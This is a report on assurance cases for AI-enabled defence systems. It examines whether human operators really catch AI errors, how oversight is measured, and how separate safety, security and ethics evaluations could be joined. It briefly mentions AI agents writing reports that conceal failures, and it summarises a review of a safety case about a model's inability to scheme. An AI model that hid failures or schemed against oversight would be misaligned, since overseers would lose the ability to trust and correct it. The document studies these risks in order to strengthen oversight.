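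Closing an oversight post does not necessarily remove a duplicate test. The military services' teams may go on testing the same operators separately, with one fewer reviewer who could notice the duplication.

The cuts also fell unevenly. By GAO's figures, the cyber assessment programme still had 9 of its previous 10 civilian posts in January 2026, while the land and expeditionary warfare area had 5 of 19. GAO also found that stopping a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months. Some of the office's remaining staff feared that the military services could use a faster acquisition route to avoid certain operational tests. If that happened, some "Measured" entries that now look like duplication could become gaps.

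## The claim that an operator will catch and correct errors, premise by premise

The case for keeping an operator in charge of an AI-enabled system usually depends on the claim that a trained operator will detect and correct a harmful output in time. A safety engineer who counts human intervention as a safeguard relies on this claim, as does a commander who will answer for the result. Each of the four evaluations tests parts of the claim, but none is required to test all of it.

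*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object. The sentence about the trained operator is too vague to be true or false. A usable version for the vehicle classifier might be that operators who have finished the course correct at least 90 per cent of wrong labels before the unit acts on them. The 90 per cent figure is invented, but a real programme would have to choose one, because no operator catches every error.

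### Five premises and two conditions

The operator corrects a particular error only if all five premises in the table hold. The last two rows are conditions on the whole claim.

| Premise or condition | Evidence that would support it | Evaluation that usually produces it |
|---|---|---|
| The display shows the information the operator needs | For each wrong output in a test, a record of whether anything on the screen could have revealed the error | Suitability |
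| The operator understands the information and the system's limits | Operators' predictions of what the system will do in unfamiliar cases | Suitability, and ethics for traceability |
| The operator has enough time and attention | Response times and workload on a realistic shift, with unannounced errors | Safety for the time limit, suitability for the workload |
| The operator has the authority to act | Written duties, and trials of whether operators reject outputs under pressure | Ethics |
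| The means of intervention works | Trials that run from the operator's action to the end of the danger | Safety, and ethics for governability |
| The claim holds under attack | The same trials with an adversary interfering | Security |
| The people tested resemble those who will serve | A comparison of the test crew's skill, training and fatigue with the unit's | Suitability, in operational testing |

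Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) drew up a similar list in *Keeping an Eye on AI* after an interdisciplinary seminar. They ask whether the relevant information is available, whether overseers notice it and interpret it correctly, whether overseers have the skill, willingness and permission to act, and whether a workable intervention exists. They judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so an operator's presence alone is not enough. The framework gives no success rates for these conditions, so testers have to measure them for each system.

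### Seeing and understanding the error

An accurate display may still omit the fact that would reveal a mistake. Designers choose what to show partly based on errors they already know about, so a new kind of error may not show on the screen. The risk is greater when the AI writes the account that the operator reads. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that AI agents, which carry out many steps without direct human involvement, can produce reports that conceal failures. The operator therefore needs a record of the agent's actions that the agent did not write.

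Operators can also miss errors when they have the information needed to catch them. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance, even though they had the scans as well as the AI's answer.

An experiment on programming shows in more detail where people go wrong. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete short Python tasks with an AI coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the checks supplied with the task. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functions. They then traced how far participants got in each of the 71 usable tasks with a silent defect.

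| Stage | Tasks that reached it | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| The agent delivers code with a silent defect | 71 | |
| The participant examines a relevant risk | 40 | 56% |
| This produces evidence of the defect | 35 | 88% |
| The participant recognises the defect | 30 | 86% |
| The participant fixes it | 26 | 87% |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, bringing the total to 28, or 39 per cent. The largest loss came at the start, because many participants did not know what to look for. For example, one program added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Testing a charge with an equal refund would reveal this, but rerunning the supplied example might not. In 23 tasks, participants made only general checks, such as rerunning the example, and in six they relied on the supplied checks alone.

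An operator may know that the system makes mistakes and still not know which check would expose the one on the screen, which is a serious defeater for the premise about understanding. Asking operators how sure they are won't settle whether they know, because participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, but skill in Python did. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the defects and advanced programmers 57 per cent, though these groups had only six and seven people. Knowledge of the subject may therefore be better evidence of understanding than hours spent with the tool.

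The participants were not trained operators, and some said the tasks felt unimportant. A military crew's rates could be very different, but testers could trace its decisions in the same way. For the classifier, testers could record whether the operator opened the picture, looked at the part that showed a bus, recognised the bus and changed the label.

### Time and attention

Catching an error usually takes longer than missing it. In the coding experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. An operator with only enough time to approve a correct output may therefore have too little time to fix a wrong one.

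A short trial can also overstate how attentive people will be in service. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop paying close attention to them. Their position paper is based on earlier research, but Dissanayake and colleagues found signs of how quickly attention might fade. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the evidence is weak, but it gives testers a reason to leave long and varied gaps between planted errors.

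How much checking a system needs is hard to predict from its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76 per cent, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's. At 1,000 tasks a day and two minutes per review, the first system would need about 13 hours of review a day and the second about 10. If a programme switched to the system that needs more review but kept the same crew, operators could be unable to give the work the attention that the assurance argument relied on.

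For AI agents that take many steps, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that a person cannot approve every action. An operator can monitor the agent and step in when something looks wrong, but needs a signal that distinguishes a bad action from an unusual one. Whether the premise about attention holds then depends on the quality of that signal as well as on the operator.

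### Authority and the means to intervene

An operator may have written permission to reject an output but be unable to do so in practice. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls this "fictional human oversight", which looks like human control although the reviewer has no practical capacity for independent judgement. Organisational pressure can produce it. For example, if a commander praises crews for speed, an operator who has delayed three strikes to check the labels and found two labels correct may not delay a fourth.

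Documents that name the operator and list the training completed will not show whether the operator can reject the system's errors in practice. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* recommends testing this reviewing power explicitly. For example, a superior officer could press for quick answers while wrong labels appear, and testers could count how many of those labels the operators still reject.

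Giving authority to more people doesn't necessarily help. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, they found that having two designated overseers risked diffusing responsibility. Motivation matters too. According to *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), people who oversee a highly accurate system can feel useless because it leaves them little to contribute. An operator who feels this way may rarely think to intervene, even with full authority to do so.

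The last premise is often the easiest to support, since engineers can test a stop button thousands of times. But stopping a system does not always correct its output. If the classifier sends its labels straight to a shared map, an operator may correct a label after three other units have already copied it. An AI agent may delete files or make a payment before anyone stops it. A trial should therefore continue until the harm can no longer happen, even if the button responded immediately. It should also include faults that affect the output and the control together, such as a frozen computer that leaves an old label on the screen and does not register the operator's click.

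### How small weaknesses add up

Suppose testers put these invented success rates on the five premises and follow 1,000 wrong labels through them.

| Premise | Success rate | Wrong labels still on course for correction |
|---|---|---|
| The display shows the needed information | 0.98 | 980 |
| The operator understands it | 0.95 | 931 |
| The operator has time and attention | 0.90 | 838 |
| The operator has the authority to act | 0.95 | 796 |
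| The means of intervention works | 0.99 | 788 |

The overall rate is the product:

0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.99 ≈ 0.79

About 21 per cent of the wrong labels get through, so the claim that operators correct at least 90 per cent is false. Five separate reports, one on each premise, could still all give accurate success rates of 90 per cent or more. If the five rates were equal, each would have to be about 98 per cent for operators to correct 90 per cent of the wrong labels.

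Multiplying the rates is valid only if each rate is conditional on the earlier steps. The 0.90 must mean that, of the errors the display revealed and the operators understood, operators had enough time and attention for 90%. A rate for all operators and all errors can be badly wrong here.

Suppose operators recognise 60 of 100 wrong labels and correct 30 of those within the time limit. They immediately accept the other 40, so those responses also meet the limit. A tester who timed every response would report that operators met the limit in 70 per cent of cases. Multiplying 0.60 by 0.70 gives a correction rate of 42 per cent, but operators corrected only 30 per cent of the wrong labels in time. The conditional rate, which counts only recognised errors, is 30 out of 60, or 0.50, and 0.60 × 0.50 gives the correct 30 per cent.

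Multiplying the separate averages for understanding and speed can also understate operators' performance. This happens when the same quiet periods help operators understand the situation better and give them more time to act, so that understanding and speed tend to occur together.

A trial of the whole task is still necessary. Separate tests often use different people, cases and workloads, so their results may not be the conditional rates that the calculation needs. The list of premises could also be incomplete. For example, two operators might see the same bus and each expect the other to report it, which no test of a single operator would reveal. People can also succeed in unexpected ways. In the coding experiment, the four conditional rates multiply to 37 per cent, but the actual success rate was 39 per cent because participants fixed two defects by other routes.

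If a whole-task trial records only the final result, the programme can't tell from a score of 79 per cent whether to improve the display or add a second operator. Logging each step would help, but the later steps will have fewer cases. Only 30 of the 71 coding tasks showed whether participants could fix a defect after recognising it, so a programme may need extra trials of the last steps.

### Attackers and unrepresentative crews

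An attack can lower several of the five rates at once, so resistance to attack should not go into the calculation as a sixth factor. An adversary might hide information, make a false label believable and delay the stop command. If the five rates under attack were 0.80, 0.70, 0.85, 0.95 and 0.90, the product would be about 0.41. A programme should report this separately from the 0.79. An average weighted by how often attacks occur would be misleading, because an adversary can wait for the moment when a wrong label does the most damage.

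The main defeater for a good result under attack is that the testers' attack was easier to notice than a real one would be. A result of 0.41 therefore applies only to the attacks in the trial, and a cleverer adversary might do better.

If the test crew differs from the people who will operate the system, all five rates may be wrong. In the coding experiment, a team that recruited only advanced programmers would have found a success rate of 57 per cent and missed the beginners' rate of 17 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, add that human-factors guidance typically focuses on trained operators, while untrained members of the public may also use AI systems. A claim about trained operators does not cover, for example, an untrained clerk from another unit who uses the system.

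Operators may also lose skills through lack of practice. If, as Mitchell and colleagues argue, prolonged use of AI weakens the skills that oversight requires, a trial of even a well-chosen crew in its first month may overstate how many errors the same people would catch two years later.

### An outside review of reliance on oversight

Developers of the most advanced AI models have begun to publish safety cases. In one from 2025, Google DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. Part of the argument assumed that people would oversee the model at least as well as companies oversee their employees.

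*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) concludes that this reliance on human oversight was unjustified. The published case did not specify who would review the model's work, who could approve it, how quickly they could intervene or how they would shut the model down. The paper also argues that overseeing AI differs from overseeing an employee, because AI can work faster and produce more than people can realistically check, and the people checking are subject to automation bias, alert fatigue and time pressure.

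Several of these objections concern premises about time, authority and the means of intervention. They show that the safety case had not established its claim about oversight, not that oversight would fail. DeepMind's paper had already listed related doubts, including that people might trust AI more than they trust human colleagues. The company had a chance to comment on a draft of the review but does not appear to have published a reply.

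### Whether to express confidence as a number

The 0.79 is a success rate, so it belongs in the claim. Confidence is how strongly the evidence justifies believing the whole claim, including that rate. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a weather forecaster who predicts a sunny day. If the forecaster's sunny forecasts are right 19 times out of 20, we can be 95 per cent confident that the day will be sunny.

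Some confidence figures come directly from data. If operators corrected 79 of 100 wrong labels in a whole-task trial, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 70 to 86 per cent, assuming independent trials. The evidence would then support a claim of at least 70 per cent and contradict a claim of at least 90. But the interval allows only for chance, not for the possibility that the crew was unusually good or the planted errors unusually obvious.

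An assessor could try to include those doubts in one overall figure. Barrett, Fox and colleagues did this for a seven-part fragment of a safety case about cyber misuse. To reach 95 per cent confidence overall, they needed about 99.3 per cent in each part. They got nearly the same answer whether they multiplied the seven figures or subtracted the seven doubts of 0.7 per cent from 100.

The operator claim also has seven parts, if the two conditions count as parts. If an assessor is 90 per cent confident in each part and the doubts are independent, multiplying gives an overall confidence of 48 per cent. The doubts probably aren't independent, because one unrepresentative crew could spoil the evidence for several premises. Overall confidence could be anywhere from 30 per cent, if the doubts never overlap and so add up to 70 per cent, to 90 per cent, if they overlap completely. A single figure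 is therefore of little use unless the assessor can explain how the doubts are related.

People who write assurance cases tend to be wary of such numbers. In *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 of them, who preferred qualitative methods. The most common were review by colleagues, searching for defeaters and comparison with checklists. The paper also describes earlier work by Graydon and Holloway, who had little success reproducing published examples of numerical methods or found the results implausible. They concluded that these methods needed further validation before anyone used them to help decide whether to field a critical system.

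Effort may be a smaller obstacle. Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, estimate that three numerical methods would take about 13, 14 and 26 hours for an argument with some 350 elements. Their model allows an average of five minutes to assess each piece of evidence. That is hardly enough time to judge whether a test crew resembles the units that will receive the system, though it may be enough to confirm that someone signed a report.

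Numbers have some advantages over words. Barrett, Fox and colleagues found credible figures hard to produce, but producing them could improve the safety case, and the figures could help a team decide which doubt to investigate first. According to *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), a qualitative defeater either refutes a claim or leaves it unchanged. This fits poorly when a problem only weakens the evidence, such as a test crew that was slightly more experienced than the unit.

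The most defensible operator claim includes a measured success rate and its uncertainty interval, given separately under normal conditions and under attack, with the remaining doubts described in words. An assessor can rank these doubts with rough numbers, but should not multiply the numbers and present the result as the probability that the claim is true. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) similarly allows a claim to contain a numerical estimate, with doubts about it recorded as defeaters.

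The official who accepts the claim also has to understand it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that decision-makers show they can explain a safety argument, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. The researchers have designed tests for this but have not yet tried them on anyone. For the classifier, a reasonable test question would be how the 79 per cent would change if a commander cut the time for checking each label from 20 seconds to three.

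## Methods for joining the evaluations in one assurance case

The people who write the safety argument, the suitability finding and the ethical judgement have to agree on how the three fit together before one trial of operators can support them all. Some published methods put every evaluation under a single claim. Others keep the arguments separate and either set the points at which teams exchange findings or give all the teams the same analysis to work from.

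### One claim for a defence system

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) puts the same claim at the top of the assurance case for every military AI system. The claim is that, within its defined scope and throughout its life, the system will achieve its intended outcomes "without introducing unacceptable risks". Most of the team works for the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer.

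The claim covers both effectiveness and risk, and the framework counts damage to people, property, society or the mission as harm. Harm therefore includes letting a missile truck drive past because the operator ignored a correct label, as well as firing at a school bus.

The work has three phases. Developers first describe the system, including how people will interact with the AI and might misuse it. They also write sub-claims and decide what evidence each one needs and who will review it. They then test, fix and retest until the relevant stakeholders accept the case. Once the system is in service, they monitor it, collect feedback from operators and reassess it after major changes.

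Kapusta and colleagues argue that separate reviews can each pass a system that is unsafe as a whole. A penetration tester may look only for familiar software weaknesses, while a safety board checks a robot's mechanical reliability. Neither would discover that a doctored image can make the robot move dangerously. Developers must also rerun tests or write slightly different reports for different offices when reviews are separate.

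The framework leaves the sub-claims, the methods, the roles and the acceptable level of risk to each programme. A team could write a sub-claim about "trained users" without saying how long those users have to check a label, and the framework would not expose the omission. It counts operators among the stakeholders whose confidence matters, but an operator can be confident and mistaken, as the school bus operator was. Kapusta and colleagues report no trial of the framework and say that practical use will require more detail.

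### York's arguments, from ethics down to training data

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York, 2025) sets out a balanced, integrated and grounded (BIG) argument with an ethics argument at the top. Safety arguments for one or more whole systems support the ethics argument, and arguments about the AI models inside each system support the safety arguments.

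The template for the system argument is SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments). Its main claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life, both inside and outside the conditions its designers intended. Engineers identify hazardous scenarios and derive safety requirements and operating limits from them.

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) traces the requirements placed on the model through six stages: scoping, requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. An AI that recommends treatment for sepsis shows how this can work. Sudden changes in the dose of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, can seriously harm a patient. The original model recommended a large change in 35 per cent of cases, compared with 3 per cent for clinicians treating the same patients. After the engineers gave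 the model information about the change in dose and added a penalty for large changes during training, the figure fell to 8 per cent.

That result connects a clinical hazard to a training detail. But it comes from comparing recommendations with past treatment, so it can't show whether a doctor would have caught the bad ones. Evidence about that belongs in the system argument, where human oversight is one possible risk control and engineers have to consider whether people will rely on the AI too much or too little.

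The system argument also needs an accurate account of how people work. Habli and colleagues describe a study of intravenous drugs in intensive care. The written procedure requires a prescription before a nurse gives a drug, but in an emergency the nurse may act on a doctor's spoken advice and receive the prescription later. Software that refused to proceed without an electronic prescription would follow the procedure but could delay urgent treatment.

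For the vehicle classifier, AMLAS would cover the error rate, SACE would cover the operator's check, and the ethics argument would cover the operator's freedom to reject a label. Habli and colleagues call for closer integration with security, but the structure has no separate security argument, so a defence team would have to add one.

### The ethics argument

*A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) provides the ethics template. It defines using a system as ethically acceptable if the people the system affects could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy it.

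To support that claim, a team draws up three tables listing the benefits for each affected group, the remaining risks, and the constraints on people's ability to act on their own reasons. A justice argument then compares the tables. No group may bear risk without benefit, and a group that bears risk for very little benefit should receive compensation. The system must not entrench existing inequalities. Specialists and representatives of the affected groups negotiate the remaining trade-offs until none of them has to accept an unpalatable compromise. A supporting argument about transparency gives them the information they need.

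Operators appear mainly in the part about human autonomy, which distinguishes rational from physical control. Physical control means that people can stop the system, which requires time, knowledge, skill and controls within reach. These conditions overlap with the premises of the claim that operators catch errors, so the same trial could supply evidence for both. Rational control means, among other things, that the system does not mislead people. A system that displays a guess as fact could fail this condition even if operators can stop it.

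Porter and colleagues illustrate the pattern with an imagined robo-taxi service, and it would be much harder to apply to a weapon. Someone who lives beside the road may bear a risk from the vehicle classifier and get nothing in return. The pattern's working assumption is that nobody should deploy a system that unavoidably exposes anyone to risk without benefit. Read literally, this could rule out many weapons, so a defence team would have to justify a different standard. The pattern also leaves responsibility to a separate argument, so it does not settle who should answer for a wrong shot.

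### Two arguments that exchange findings

Safety and security engineers have tried many times to merge their analyses. In *Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)*, Johnson, Gheraibia and Kelly (2020) say that no merged method has been widely adopted for safety-critical systems, perhaps because such methods ignore differences between the fields. Engineers expect a safety case to stay valid until the system or its use changes substantially, but a security argument may need revision whenever someone discovers a new vulnerability.

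Their alternative, independent co-assurance, keeps two arguments and two teams. The teams agree on common terms, carry out their own analyses and then meet at set points to link their results. An earlier paper, *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security* (2019), adds that both teams should write their claims in a standard form, which makes it easier to see how one claim affects another.

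Johnson and colleagues tried the linking step on two widely used standards. They took 27 design requirements from IEC 61508, which covers the functional safety of electronic systems, and 21 from Common Criteria, which covers the security of information technology. They sorted each set separately, refined the categories together until they had seven, and linked the safety and security requirements that fell in the same category. A security requirement for reliable time stamps, for example, shares a category with a safety requirement for a guaranteed maximum response time.

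They turned the links into a Bayesian network, a model in which a change in one item alters the probabilities of others. If a user reports that the time stamps are no longer reliable, the network estimates the probability that the system has broken a safety requirement on timing, failure behaviour or communication. A safety engineer can then respond without first mastering the security standard.

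The links depend on expert judgement, and the network can't represent the passage of time. The method also has no obvious place for the operator, because its technical half links requirements and its human half covers matters such as the analysts' competence. The classifier's teams would have to add their own way of sharing findings about the operator. For example, if security testers found that operators miss most plausible false labels, the safety engineers would need to know before they counted the operator's check as a safeguard.

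Johnson and colleagues expect organisations to create a new role to make these exchanges happen. In a thesis on the framework, Johnson lists unclear responsibilities and inadequate processes for accepting risk among the barriers. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Security Informed Safety* (2025) gives more guidance and uses the framework to structure a joint safety and security case.

### STPA and the school bus

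System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, is a hazard analysis that several teams can share. It treats an accident as a failure to control a system, whether or not any part has broken, so it suits the school bus case.

The analysis has four steps.

1. **Define the losses and hazards.** The losses here include the death of civilians and the failure of the mission. One hazard is that the unit fires on a vehicle that is not a military target.
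2. **Draw the control structure.** The diagram shows who or what controls each part of the system, and what information comes back.
3. **Find the unsafe control actions.** For each action in the diagram, the team considers what happens if someone omits it, takes it when it is unsafe, takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long.
4. **Find the scenarios that could cause them.** A controller may have a false belief or bad information, or may give the right command without the machine carrying it out.

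In words, a simple control diagram for the classifier would contain these links.

| From | To | What passes between them |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | Operator | Rules for firing and the time allowed for each decision |
| Camera | Classifier and operator | Video |
| Classifier | Operator | A label |
| Operator | Weapon | Approval or rejection |
| Operator | Commander | Reports of problems |

The operator's decision on approval can be unsafe in several ways. If the operator withholds approval, a real missile truck may reach a convoy. The operator may approve a shot at a bus, or approve a shot at a truck so late that a bus has taken its place on the road. An approval that stays open for several minutes may also cover vehicles that nobody has looked at.

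Suppose the teams take the second of these, an approval to fire on a bus, and trace its possible causes through the diagram.

| Cause | Type of concern | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier labels a bus as a personnel carrier, and the weapon needs only the operator's approval | Safety | Require a second sensor to agree before the weapon can fire |
| An attacker alters the video before it reaches the classifier and the operator, so the picture matches the false label | Security | Give the operator a source that does not use the same link |
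| The screen shows no uncertainty, and the operator thinks the classifier could have answered "I don't know" | Usability | Show the score, correct the training and test what operators believe |
| The commander allows three seconds for a decision but still holds the operator responsible for it | Ethics | Set the time limit from trials and make the commander answer for it |

A shared diagram also helps the teams see how one remedy affects the others. An "unknown" label would correct the operator's false belief and might prevent the wrong shot. But a usability team working alone might not consider that an attacker could try to make the classifier return "unknown" for hundreds of vehicles, leaving the operator too busy to check any of them properly.

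STPA doesn't estimate how likely any of these scenarios is, so testers still have to measure how often operators approve the wrong vehicle. It also covers only the losses that the team lists in the first step. If nobody lists unequal treatment of two provinces as a loss, the analysis is unlikely to reveal it. Ethical evaluators therefore need to join when the teams choose the losses. Security testers may want an extension designed for them, such as STPA-Sec.

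### Civil aviation's attempt at a single scheme

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has issued guidance that covers AI trustworthiness, technical assurance, human factors and safety risk together. The guidance classifies applications by how much authority people keep.

| EASA level | What the person does |
|---|---|
| 1A | Takes every decision, possibly with help in carrying it out |
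| 1B | Takes every decision with support from the AI |
| 2A | Accepts the AI's proposed solution or chooses another |
| 2B | Supervises while the AI chooses and acts, and overrides it where necessary |
| 3A | Supervises, and steps in only if the AI asks |
| 3B | Has no role, because the AI decides and acts alone |

The vehicle classifier would probably be at level 1B. Determining the level makes the operator's role explicit before anyone chooses the tests. The guidance then sets objectives, such as tolerating users' mistakes and timing explanations to suit the urgency of the situation.

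This guidance is a step towards a complete set of certification rules. The EU's AI Act amended aviation law so that future rules must take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness, so designers should check for a later text before relying on this guidance.

The Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) has helped develop a way to assess designs long before certification. *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* (Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij, 2026) covers ten areas: safety, resilience, security, human factors, accountability, responsibility, liability, efficiency, and societal and environmental sustainability.

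Assessors set criteria for each area, describe the people and machines involved, and list conditions that may vary, such as wind or a controller's reaction time. They build critical scenarios from these conditions and examine the scenarios from the viewpoint of several areas. They then rate each area acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable, or give it more than one rating if the evidence is too uncertain to choose. Finally, they improve the weakest assessments. Assessors never average the ratings, and they send the design back if any area is unacceptable.

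### The Alicante runway tool

Stroeve and colleagues applied the framework to a prototype that helps tower controllers at Alicante Airport in Spain decide the order in which aircraft use its single runway. A machine-learning model, trained on about 1,000 hours of simulated traffic, predicts when each arriving aircraft will land. Conventional optimisation software then proposes a sequence. When the sequence changes, the display blinks for ten seconds, and if the controller does nothing, the new order stays on the screen. Controllers still give every clearance by radio.

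In one scenario, the tool moves a departing aircraft ahead of an arriving one while the controller is looking at something near the runway. The controller notices the new order late, is briefly confused and then clears the departure. The arriving aircraft is now too close, and its crew has to abandon the landing. This is a human factors problem because the controller noticed the change late, and a safety problem because the aircraft came too close. It could also be a liability problem if the controller had followed bad advice.

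Controllers used the final prototype in eight sessions in a realistic tower simulator. They valued it as an extra safety net and found its explanations clear, though some came too late. They also thought the tool was somewhat cautious and sometimes inefficient. The assessors rated seven of the ten areas, leaving out security and both kinds of sustainability. Responsibility and liability might have been unacceptable. Safety, resilience, human factors and accountability might have been acceptable, but the evidence did not rule out a rating of only tolerable.

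The design team accepted all the assessors' recommended changes, including an indicator of how certain the advice was, training on when it was less reliable, and occasional work without the tool to preserve controllers' skills. The assessors also found that adapting the sequence to each controller's style might improve efficiency but could complicate teamwork and training and increase the controller's exposure to liability.

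The assessment covers more areas than any of the four defence evaluations, but its evidence has a serious gap. It doesn't show how well the controller works as a safeguard, because no one has yet tested whether controllers detect deliberately wrong sequences. Stroeve and colleagues recommend including such sequences in future simulations to measure this.

If the reported days and staff numbers mean full-time work, the simulation took 720 person-days and the other six methods together took 75. Reviewing the design against 95 human factors requirements took six people one day. Sharing simulations would therefore provide most of the potential saving in effort from joint assessment, while merging the paperwork would save comparatively little.

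### Where people have tried these methods

*Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) reviews 22 demonstration projects that a York programme supported in fields including health care, shipping and farming. Only one project used a method for understanding the wider system of work around the AI. Its researchers observed and interviewed people to recommend how the Welsh Ambulance Service could use an AI platform first piloted in Copenhagen.

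Three projects used STPA, on automated road vehicles, quarry machinery and robots that work beside people, and others might have benefited from it. A project on fruit-picking robots rated the severity of several hazards, but Preston and colleagues could not tell whether it had considered the whole system, so it may have missed others. They also found that some projects assumed a technology was "human-centred" because it affected people directly. Researchers at the university that ran the programme made these judgements afterwards. The judgements are more reliable evidence of what the projects left out than of how much harm the omissions would have caused.

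| Method | What it joins | Where the operator appears | Most realistic use described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence framework | Effectiveness and every kind of risk | As a stakeholder and a source of feedback | None |
| BIG argument | Ethics, system safety and the AI model | As a safeguard, and as someone free to disagree | Parts of it, on sepsis treatment and wildfire detection |
| Ethics pattern | Benefits, harms, autonomy and fairness | As someone who must understand and be able to stop the system | An imagined robo-taxi service |
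| Co-assurance | Safety and security | Nowhere explicitly | Requirements from two standards |
| STPA | Whatever losses the team chooses | As a controller who may hold false beliefs | Three York projects |
| NLR framework | Ten areas of performance | As a participant in shared scenarios | A prototype in a tower simulator |

No trial in the table compared a joined assessment with separate evaluations of the same system, so it is unknown how much testing a joined case would save or how many gaps it would close. STPA and the NLR framework have the best practical support, but neither produces a finished assurance case by itself.

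### A shared operator module

The methods can be combined. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) describes assurance cases built from modules. Each module guarantees something as long as certain assumptions hold, and engineers check that one module's guarantees satisfy another's assumptions. For example, an infrared camera may reliably detect workers only if their clothing lets enough body heat through, in which case the factory has to restrict what people wear.

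A module about operators could work the same way. A hypothetical module for the vehicle classifier might guarantee that operators correct at least 70 per cent of wrong labels before the unit acts on them. Its assumptions would be that the operators have passed the current course, watch no more than two feeds, have 20 seconds for each label and are not under attack. Four claims could then rely on the module.

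| Claim | What it takes from the module | What it still has to show |
|---|---|---|
| The risk of firing on a civilian vehicle is acceptable | The correction rate on the classifier's real errors | How often an uncorrected label leads to a shot |
| Ordinary units can use and sustain the classifier | The correction rate, with the workload and training behind it | That maintenance and support are adequate |
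| The mission can continue despite tampering | A separate correction rate, measured under attack | That defenders can find the intruder and restore the system |
| Operators exercise appropriate judgement | Whether their decisions follow the facts, and whether they can reject a label under pressure | What level of judgement is appropriate, and who answers for mistakes |

The main advantage is that mismatches become visible. Suppose the safety engineers assume that operators correct 90 per cent of wrong labels, but the module guarantees only 70 per cent. Three times as many wrong labels could then get through as the engineers expect. They can't connect their claim to the module until they lower their assumption or somebody improves the operators' performance.

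The module needs an owner with the authority to refuse such a connection. The human-system integration team is the natural choice because it already studies tasks, training and workload. The safety, security and ethics teams should still help write the assumptions and choose the cases for the trial.

### A rule for conflicts

A change that helps one claim can damage another. Suppose the safety team wants a warning whenever the classifier's score is low. In a busy shift the operator sees 1,000 labels, of which 50 are wrong, but has time to check only 120 properly. The operator corrects 90 per cent of the wrong labels he or she checks. If there are more than 120 warnings, which ones get checked is a matter of chance.

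| Warnings per shift | Wrong labels with a warning | Wrong labels checked | Wrong labels corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6 | About 5 |
| 100 | 40 | 40 | 36 |
| 200 | 45 | 27 | About 24 |

A safety engineer who looked only at the second column would choose 200 warnings, because they cover five more errors. A workload specialist might prefer none. But operators correct the most errors with 100 warnings, and the teams would discover this only by testing the warnings and the workload together.

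The programme could settle such conflicts with a rule agreed before the trial:

1. Each team states the minimum result that its claim needs. Here the safety team might require operators to correct at least 35 of the 50 errors, and the suitability team might allow no more than 120 checks in a shift.
2. Testers try every option with comparable crews under the same conditions.
3. The programme rejects any option that misses a minimum, however well it does on the others.
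4. Of the options that remain, it chooses the one with the least risk of serious harm.
5. If none remains, it changes the design or narrows the permitted use, for example by giving each operator fewer feeds.

In this case only the option with 100 warnings passes. Step 3 follows the NLR framework, in which a good score in one area cannot offset an unacceptable score in another. York's wildfire example also limits both missed fires and false alerts. The satellite system must identify 95 per cent of the active fires it observes, and it may raise no more false alerts than an existing service, which averages 52 a month.

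Some conflicts will involve value judgments that no trial can settle, such as whether to accept more risk to bystanders to protect a convoy. An official with authority over both risks should make these judgments and record the reasons and who bears the risk.

### Objections to a joined case

A case that contains everything may become too large for anyone to understand, and the official who signs it may simply trust that somebody else has read it. Dividing the case into modules helps. If ten assessments each made their own assumptions about the operator, reviewers would have to check 45 pairs for contradictions. With one operator module shared by all ten, they would have ten connections to check. The specialists could keep the rest of their arguments separate, as the safety and security teams do in co-assurance.

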